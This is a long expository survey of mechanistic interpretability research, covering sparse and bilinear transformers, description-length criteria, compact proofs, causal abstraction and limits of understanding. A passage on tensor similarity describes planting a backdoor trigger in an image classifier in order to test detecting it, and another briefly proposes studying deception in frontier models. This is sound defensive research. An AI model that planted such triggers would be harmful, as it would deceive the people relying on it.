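Pruning starts from a task, so it doesn't tell us what a weight does on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested weights from MLP layers without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large collection of text where the predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python conditions for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

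A good condition has to include the places where the weight matters and exclude the others. When a weight is removed, restoring it only where the condition holds has to undo at least 75 per cent of the increase in loss, and restoring it only everywhere else has to undo at most 25 per cent. The condition also has to be false for at least half of all tokens. For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the condition holds brings the loss down to 2.002, that undoes 80 per cent of the increase. If restoring it only everywhere else brings the loss down to 2.009, that undoes 10 per cent, so the condition meets both limits.

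The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight had to pass reliably on ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the condition | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

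The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same stories. The other two were trained on different kinds of text. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The percentages depend on the language model that writes the conditions. Using a different one changed some percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

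The method therefore finds no reliable short description for about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in the best model. Some of these weights may have one that the conditions can't express, because a condition about a few neighbouring tokens can't easily capture whether the code is inside an open string. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, since its condition specifies when the weight matters but not what it contributes. Still, the method can reveal detail that a neuron's activation doesn't show. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate conditions, several of them for numbers with one, two or three digits.

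### Bridges to a dense model

A circuit in a sparse model doesn't explain a dense model already in use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with bridges to an existing dense model. Before each attention block and each MLP, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. During training, the researchers start a run in one model, switch to the other at a single point and require the result to match the dense model's prediction. This makes the sparse model a replacement model for the dense one.

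They tested the bridges on two dense-model behaviours. In the sparse model, they found a coordinate that records the type of quotation mark and calculated how it would change if a double mark were a single one. They passed this change through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change made the dense model more likely to write a colon after `return True`, as if the line had begun with `while`, but the effect was weaker.

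These results show that the sparse model can be used to find directions that matter in the dense one, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps. Gao and colleagues picked both coordinates by hand, and they call the work on bridges preliminary.

### The price of the zeros

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Much of this gap arises because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered. On one common chip, the units that multiply solid blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Better software could close part of the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also had not managed to go beyond tens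 of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says a downside of weight sparsity is that it requires training a new model. He accepts this because weight sparsity guarantees that each part of the model interacts with only a few others, without the meaningless connections that make the weights between transcoder features hard to read.

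### Layers that multiply

A less drastic option is to keep all the weights and replace the nonlinearity that stops path expansion. A bilinear layer multiplies the input x by two matrices and then multiplies the results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

If w and v are the rows of W and V for one output, that output is (w·x)(v·x), or xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. This is a quadratic form, a sum of products of pairs of inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number. These numbers form a matrix called the interaction matrix.

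If w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the output is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), and the interaction matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1). Its entries are the coefficients in the expansion x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ − x₂². The two middle terms cancel because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal. To remove this redundancy, we can symmetrise the matrix by averaging it with its mirror image across the diagonal, which gives rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

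The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are perpendicular directions that contribute to the output separately. Here they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with eigenvalues of 1 and −1, so the output is x₁² − x₂². For the input (3, 1), this gives 9 − 1 = 8, the same as 4 × 2. Anyone who has the eigenvectors knows from the weights alone that a larger x₁ raises the output, a larger x₂ lowers it, and their signs make no difference. (Adding a constant 1 to the input lets a layer respond to signs as well.)

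In a real layer, another matrix mixes many such products, and their interaction matrices add up. With 768 inputs, the symmetrised total contains 295,296 different numbers and can have 768 eigenvectors. The method's description is therefore always exact, but it is short only if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest.

Pearce and colleagues applied this analysis to trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, which first appeared in 2024. According to *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), they showed that each class a network can choose has its own interaction matrix, which can be studied through its eigenvectors. Nema and colleagues argue that bilinear layers also learn such components independently, so an engineer could remove one without disturbing the others. In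 the example above, deleting the component with eigenvalue −1 leaves x₁². Nema and colleagues report that bilinear networks recovered the true structure of tasks such as modular arithmetic, while networks with ordinary nonlinearities did not. However, their proof assumes that the learned matrix is already aligned with the components of the correct one, and they make the claim only for tasks with an algebraic structure.

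### Bilinear transformers

Attention needs a similar change, because softmax isn't a polynomial. Instead of applying softmax, a bilinear attention head computes two sets of match scores and multiplies them together. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and the value adds one more factor, so the output is a polynomial of degree five. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so two such layers reach degree 25.

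Such a polynomial is too large to write out in full. Even two bilinear MLP layers produce a polynomial of degree four, and with 768 inputs, a complete table of coefficients for a single output would have about 350 billion entries. Researchers can still calculate some properties of the whole polynomial by going through the layers one at a time.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, cite earlier studies to say that bilinear transformers perform about as well as standard ones on language tasks, but do not make the comparison themselves. They acknowledge that few people will adopt these models on a large scale if they turn out to perform worse. Switching to bilinear layers is a modest change, however, because they are a simplified form of the gated layers that many current language models use.

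### Comparing whole networks from their weights

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the algebra to measure how similar two networks are. Comparing the weights directly doesn't work, because different weights can compute the same function. For instance, a layer can compute x₁² − x₂² by subtracting x₂ × x₂ from x₁ × x₁, or by multiplying x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂. Comparing outputs on test data isn't enough either, because two networks can agree on every example tested and differ on other inputs.

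Their measure, tensor similarity, symmetrises the coefficients and then calculates how closely two networks agree, on average, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. For f = x₁² − x₂² and h = x₁², the averages of fh, f² and h² are 2, 4 and 3, so the similarity is 2/√(4 × 3), or about 0.58. These averages can be calculated from the coefficients without any data. The score is 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

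A backdoor makes a good test because it is designed to stay hidden on normal data. The researchers trained a network to read house numbers, then continued training it after adding a small black diamond to a tenth of the images and labelling those images as 9. The network then read 96 per cent of marked images as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary test images was still 81 per cent. The table shows how sharply each measure distinguished the network before the backdoor was added from the network afterwards.

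| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

Testing on marked images works best, but only someone who already knows about the diamond can do it. Tensor similarity detects the change without that knowledge, and checking the ten outputs separately shows which digit the change affects. However, tensor similarity requires a clean version of the network for comparison, and it doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible for the change.

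The measure also shows less than the paper sometimes suggests. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say it can verify that two networks follow identical internal logic, but the two ways of computing x₁² − x₂² use different steps and still have a similarity of 1. A perfect score therefore shows only that the outputs match. Random inputs are also very unlike real images or text, and a difference that matters in practice may have little effect on the average.

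The largest language model in these tests had two layers of attention and no MLPs. The researchers saved 101 versions of it during training, and tensor similarity divided them into clearer stages than other measures did. The researchers did not use the weights to work out what the model computes, so the results show that the weights are easier to compare, but not yet that they can be understood.

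### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs, is much larger, with 8.4 billion parameters. Its designers added a layer of concepts, some supervised and some unsupervised, rather than trying to make every weight readable. Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the supervised concepts have names before training starts.

The developers' paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), describes a system called Atlas that annotates text with concepts. The model learns to predict these annotations from its own activations. It computes a number between 0 and 1 for every supervised concept, and a user can overwrite that number while the model runs. For example, a user can raise the number for chest pain from 0.2 to 1 and see how the answer changes.

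According to the developers, Steerling came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, each of which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It was trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with extra code and mathematics. The result suggests that the concept layer doesn't severely reduce performance, but this comparison can't measure its exact effect, because part of the gap may come from the shorter training. An ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power would be a better comparison.

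*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a test of Steerling that seems to be independent of the company. It counts 33,732 supervised concepts in the model, describes them as medical, and uses the overwriting function to try to correct the model's mistakes. It also applies other methods to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model. Its title gives the overall conclusion that such methods "cannot correct language model errors" even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. Changing a named concept is therefore not necessarily a reliable way to change the answer.

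We also can't tell from a long list of concepts how much of the output depends on them. Barbiero's diagram of Steerling includes a residual path that could carry information past the concepts, and the unsupervised concepts could carry some of it too. To measure how much the output depends on the named concepts, we would need to ablate only those and compare the rise in loss with the rise from ablating the whole layer. Benchmark scores can't replace this measurement, because a model could score just as well if most of its information bypassed the named concepts.

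### Would anyone build a frontier model this way?

The most capable models are already very expensive to train, so a method that multiplies the cost by 100 or more is not an option for them, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Steerling's cost is far easier to accept, but it makes only the concept layer readable and leaves the layers that determine which concepts are present unexplained. Bilinear transformers might avoid this trade-off if they do perform as well as standard ones, although reading a deep one is an unsolved problem.

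The best reply to the cost objection is that a readable model can be worth having even if researchers only study it. Biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about other animals, and Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models, up to the ability of GPT-3, to learn about other models. If sparse and dense transformers tend to solve problems in the same way, researchers could use circuits found in the readable sparse models to decide what to look for in dense ones.

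There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work in similar ways. They tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points. More specifically, the bracket-counting circuit in a sparse model led researchers to a mistake in dense models that they might not have thought to test for. Both findings concern behaviour, though, and two models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Bridges test more directly whether the mechanisms match, but the published examples so far involve small models and choices such as which quotation mark to use.

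It is also unclear how far the comparison with fruit flies extends. In a comment on Gao's forum post about the paper, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels, and a small model of Python code may have no equivalent of them. Gao and colleagues propose to train a sparse model with bridges on only a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal, so that they could apply the method to a frontier model at a lower cost. This would not explain the whole model, and it would work only if the researchers could collect examples of the behaviour in advance.

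## What makes one description of a network better than another, and is there only one right one?

The methods described so far can give several descriptions of the same network. A researcher might explain one MLP through its neurons, a transcoder's features or the rank-one parts of its weights. Researchers also report different scores for these methods, such as prediction error, the number of active features or the size of a circuit. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common standard based on description length.

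### Wiring and contents

Gauderis and colleagues separate a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is a diagram of boxes connected by wires. The semantics is what the boxes compute, for instance the numbers in a weight matrix. Training changes what the boxes compute but not how they are wired. Different wirings can produce the same outputs, because one large box can often be split into several small ones.

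An explanation has to agree with both the network's wiring and the contents of its boxes. Suppose a researcher labels a box "detects opening brackets" because of its place in a circuit, but the box responds to all punctuation. The label fits the wiring but not the contents. The opposite mistake is to describe what a network does without linking the description to any of its boxes. Two networks that do modular addition by different methods would then get the same explanation.

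This requirement is still too easy to meet, because "a mathematical function" is a true description of every part. Gauderis and colleagues add that each explanation must be detailed enough to rebuild its part to within a chosen tolerance. They reason that anyone who can rebuild every part can also rebuild the whole. This is strictly true only if the tolerance is zero, because small errors in many parts can add up, as they did when Yan and colleagues replaced every matrix in GPT-2.

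The framework also shows what each method gives up. Transcoders that imitate each MLP separately miss regularities that span several layers. Attribution graphs only have to match the model as a whole, so some of their parts may not correspond to anything in particular in the original model. Looser matching makes natural parts easier to find but harder to trace back to the original.

### Two kinds of cost

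Among the explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the one with the lowest total cost in bits:

total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to write down the wiring and the contents of every box. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to translate those contents into terms a person understands, so it varies from person to person.

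One worked example is the representation cost of a small linear classifier that turns 64 inputs into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight adds 8 bits, and each box or wire adds 16.

| Wiring | Boxes and wires | Weights | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, with the colour box also reading from the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
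| Three boxes, with colour kept separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version leaves out eight weights, so it gives the same outputs only if those weights contributed nothing.

Gauderis and colleagues say that the direction of the change matters more than the number of bits assigned to each part, but changing those numbers can reverse the direction. If each box or wire took 80 bits, the single box would take 2,288 bits and the last version 2,320. The last version also isn't the shortest possible. Because the classifier is linear, two boxes that each turn 32 inputs into two scores could do the same job with 128 weights, which would take 1,136 bits under the original assignment. This would remove an intermediate step from the animal pathway, which is an improvement only if nobody needs to know about that step.

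The parsimony criterion counts the bits needed to interpret a network's description as well as the bits needed to write it down. A rewriting therefore shortens the whole explanation only if it saves more bits in the description than it adds to the interpretation. As a made-up example, suppose a network takes 2,000 bits to write down and 300 to interpret, for a total of 2,300. One rewriting takes 1,700 and 450, which lowers the total to 2,150. Another takes 1,600 and 900, perhaps because it replaces many simple parts with a few complicated ones. The criterion rejects this second rewriting, even though its description is the shorter of the two, because the total rises to 2,500.

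The calculation is simple, but nobody knows how to measure how hard a description is to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to forms people are likely to find readable, such as sparse ones. If the code ranks descriptions in the same order as people would, shortening a description also makes it easier to read. But we would need to test whether the code does this, and the research on classification trees has already shown that size is a poor guide to readability. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the criterion on trained networks or readers.

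### Proving that a network works

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation of a network by using it to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the guaranteed accuracy close to the true accuracy. The test doesn't require anyone to judge how readable the explanation is.

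Their networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP or layer normalisation. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

One can prove this by running a network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million), which requires no understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by studying how the network works. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets about 12 times as much as 38.

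The first shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), it must also be right on inputs that mix them. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being looked at. The proof assumes the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

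| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is another 16 times shorter, but its guarantee is much weaker.

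The last two rows show how knowing more about a network can strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that two contributions to a score are 0 and 10 for one token, and 10 and 0 for another. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst value of each contribution separately can guarantee only 0. An analyst who knows that the second contribution depends mainly on the token can add its average for each token to the first contribution before looking for the worst case, which raises the guarantee to 10. This trick accounts for the difference between 34.9 and 70.2 per cent.

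Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Some replace the table of attention scores with a single outer product that captures only the size of the number. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks in which this replacement was more accurate. The method therefore favors explanations that are faithful as well as short.

Its main weakness is unexplained noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. The small errors don't build up like this in the real network, but you can't assume that in a proof without a reason. They suspect that there is often no short reason, which would be a serious problem in networks with many layers. They also found no way to shorten the part of the proof about copying.

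In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science and consider compact proofs promising because they take many of these standards into account. To show why such standards are needed, they describe a case in which two research teams explained the same model of an algorithmic task. Both explanations seemed valid, but their mechanisms contradicted each other.

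### Swapping internal states

One of those teams may have been wrong. To find out, researchers need a test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be matched to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

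Researchers check this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, save part of its internal state, then insert that state while the network processes another input. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones.

Suppose a network reads two pairs of symbols and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. A possible algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the two results. To test it:

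1. Run the network on A A, B C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on D E, F F and save the activations that supposedly record whether the left pair matches. Here it doesn't.
3. Run the first input again with these activations inserted. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests that research on large language models can only aim for an approximate match in practice, and this proportion measures how close the match is.

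The relevant activations may be spread over many neurons, so researchers apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, meant to gather each variable into its own set of coordinates. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the transformation. The map is usually linear, for example a rotation, and it is trained to make the swaps work as well as possible.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

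The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. The most important of the proof's assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any output, each layer has some setting of its activations that produces it.

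The result follows from these two assumptions. Because every input produces different activations, the activations contain enough information to work out what the algorithm would output after a swap. Some setting of the activations makes the network give that output. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore match the network to the algorithm case by case, whatever method the network uses.

The experiments went further than the proof, which covers only networks that solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to name the recipient in a text where one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the two names appear, then uses that order to choose one. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which had learned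 nothing.

Linear maps gave more believable results. For the largest model, their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But it was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn part of the task.

When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently memorised how to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable in the network. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so a map that also works on new kinds of input is much better evidence of such a variable. It is hard to decide how new the inputs must be, though, because the maps did generalise to unseen examples containing familiar names.

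### 45,543 ways to explain one small network

Rival explanations can also come from sources other than complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues searched for such explanations in two ways.

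First, they looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own and found 85. For each circuit, they then found every way to assign logic gates to the neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

We can interpret the same neuron in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 if both inputs are 0, 0.5 if exactly one is 1, and 0.9 if both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we raise the threshold to 0.7.

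They also started from the algorithms, taking only two of the possible ways to compute XOR and looking for places in the network where interchange interventions worked every time. They found 159 such places, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

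These counts partly depend on what Méloux and colleagues chose to count. They count a circuit and the same circuit with an idle neuron added as two, even though nobody would regard them as competing theories. The neuron in the example above is ambiguous only because the explanation has to use logic gates. "It counts how many inputs are 1" describes it better than either OR or AND. But allowing other kinds of description wouldn't remove all the competing explanations, since a network can also contain several separate copies of a computation.

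Nobody can check every circuit in a large network, so it is harder to say how far the problem extends to networks of that size. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

In larger models, the circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use to look for it, much as a sparse autoencoder's features depend on its random starting point. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) address this by running a search many times on random subsets of the examples and keeping only the parts that nearly all the runs agree on. With high confidence, the decisions about those parts would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples.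 For instance, if each example has a 90 per cent chance of being left out of a run and at least 95 per cent of runs have to agree, their formula allows for five such changes.

In GPT-2 Small, this produced circuits that had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than those found by the ordinary method and were at least as accurate. Image-recognition circuits also worked better on unusual images. But a different search method could produce a different circuit that is just as stable, so stability doesn't show that a circuit is the only one.

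### Choosing between rival explanations

Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps if there is reason to think the features are linear. This excludes the most suspicious matches, but it relies on an assumption about networks that the test can't check. If a network stores a variable in a nonlinear form, researchers who allow only linear maps may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. If they allow more complicated maps, they have to decide how much extra complexity a better match is worth, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this.

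One possible answer is to compare description lengths. An analyst could add the length of the map to the length of the algorithm and prefer the smallest total. This would count heavily against the maps that fit random networks, because a map that handles each case separately takes many bits to write down. It would help less in choosing between explanations of similar length. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments simplicity never singled out one explanation.

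Simplicity can also be measured in more than one way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between the number of things an explanation refers to, the number of bits needed to state it and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. For example, a large table of random numbers counts as one thing but takes many bits to state.

Another reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Two explanations may be equally useful for predicting and controlling a network, which is all that Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding requires. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This is a good reply for an engineer who only wants to change a behaviour, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to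 know how the network normally produces it, because an intervention can work by activating a pathway that is usually inactive.

### When two explanations count as the same

Sun and Toneva instead treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Explanations that differ only in how they are written then count as the same explanation. Researchers can also ask whether two networks share an explanation without first working out what it is.

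No one can examine every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer by making variants of each network. They change only parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, so the variants should keep the same explanation. They then check whether two variants of the same network have more similar activations than two variants of different networks. They measure similarity by how well a linear formula can predict one set of activations from the other.

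Each round includes one such comparison for each network, with a point scored whenever the variant from the same network is closer. If the two networks work in the same way, this should happen about half the time, for an average of one point per round. If they work differently, the average should be close to two. The final score, congruity, is 1 minus the absolute difference between this average and 1, so it should be close to 1 for networks that work in the same way and close to 0 for networks that work differently.

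The method worked well on six list-checking programs, each of which Sun and Toneva turned into 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the two counting ones.

They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task like the one Sutter and colleagues used. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve it with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so researchers might be able to explain how the smallest one solves this task and apply that explanation to the largest.

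A middling score can't show that two networks use the same algorithm, though. GPT-2's congruity between predicting the next word and naming a word's part of speech was 0.48, even though the tasks are very different. The method also requires identifying which parts of each network matter for the task, so any mistakes in those circuits affect the scores. Because it compares activations with linear formulas, it may not work well for features with more complicated shapes.

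Sun and Toneva's definition also depends on the level of detail. Only an identical network implements an explanation that specifies every weight, while any network with the same outputs implements one that specifies only the outputs. In the XOR network, all 45,543 interpretations are the same explanation at the level of outputs, but many differ at the level of logic gates. Researchers therefore have to choose a level of detail before they can ask whether a network has only one correct explanation.

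## Can a deep network be understood in full, or only in part?

A network's weights already describe it fully at the level of arithmetic, so understanding it "in full" must refer to some higher level. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) quotes a remark that makes the same point: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a finer scale than just steering it. At the finest scale, an explanation would have to include the network's noise.

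Researchers who disagree about whether a deep network can be fully understood often agree about the network itself but differ on what counts as understanding. They also disagree about whether a network's knowledge can be stated briefly, whether human concepts are enough to express it, and whether people must understand it themselves.

### The optimistic conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that capable networks can handle cases that weren't in their training data. To do this, a network must have found regularities in that data, and a regularity is whatever makes a shorter description possible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. They conclude that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own answers, which researchers can try to extract. A short description isn't always an explanation,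 though, since a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't help anyone understand it.

People must also be able to grasp the explanation. Some of the concepts a network uses may be new to people but teachable. Others may be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the network's behaviour but cannot be translated into human terms. They conjecture that alien concepts matter little, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it.

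The idea behind the conjecture comes from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind that can explain things can likewise follow any other mind's explanations. But running a computation isn't the same as understanding it, so the conjecture needs a similar result about explanations, which nobody has proved. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They present it as something interpretability depends on, because it is unclear how the research could proceed if most of a model's concepts were alien.

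The best evidence in its favour comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from it that seemed to go beyond human knowledge and taught them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

The study shows that some machine concepts are teachable, but not how many. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) notes that the study deliberately looked for concepts that were both new and teachable, and that all four players had won a world title. Also, a grandmaster who finds the right move has learned something about chess, which is different from knowing how AlphaZero computes the move.

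### Does learned knowledge have a short form?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the trained weights may never have a compact explanation. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog.

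Games illustrate why it may be possible to understand a deep network only in part. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. If a game has 800 moves with 100 reasonable options each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games, and a rule that excludes half of them hardly helps. The useful rules also have a long tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still has a lot to learn from the rest.

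Everyday knowledge has the same problem. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network has to learn them from data. Lillicrap and Kording therefore expect that people can understand the recipe for a network (its architecture, objective and learning rule) but not everything it has learned.

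They also reject Marr's analogy with gases. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, but each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of an animal's whole life. The same objection applies to trained weights, which store what the network has learned from all its data.

However, knowledge that can't be shortened can still be readable. Nobody can reduce an encyclopedia to a page, but a reader can look up any entry and understand how the index works. If a network combines general procedures with a large store of facts, people might understand the procedures completely and the facts one at a time. Elhage and colleagues described their one-layer model similarly, comparing it to a database.

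There is also evidence that procedures can become shorter during training. In grokking, a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to handle new ones. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network's internal complexity typically falls at that point, as if a compact method had replaced the stored examples. The clearest cases involve tasks such as modular addition, for which a short method exists. Facts about balloons have no such method, so grokking doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, but it does suggest that their argument applies much better to facts than to skills.

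Lillicrap and Kording also set an unusually high standard for understanding, since they think a useful description would let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. Sharkey and colleagues ask only for enough knowledge to predict or control a network, which someone could have long before being able to build one by hand. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may eventually understand an image-recognition network, and they suggest that researchers also look for a proof that this is impossible.

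### A physics of training

If only the training recipe is compact, researchers could aim for a theory of how training works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging. They point out that the architecture, data, objective and learning rule are all explicit, and that researchers can measure every weight at every step of training.

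Their theory would mainly predict coarse statistics. One example is a scaling law, which relates a model's loss to its size. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by a fifth whenever the model becomes ten times larger. If that part is 1 for a model with 10 million parameters, it will be 0.8 at 100 million and 0.64 at a billion. An engineer can use such a law to plan a model before training it. But the law doesn't predict whether the model will correctly name the capital of Texas, or how it will compute the answer.

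Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They write that the theory "will not and should not aim to describe everything", because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology. Their optimism doesn't conflict with Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about the details of trained weights, because the two papers have different goals.

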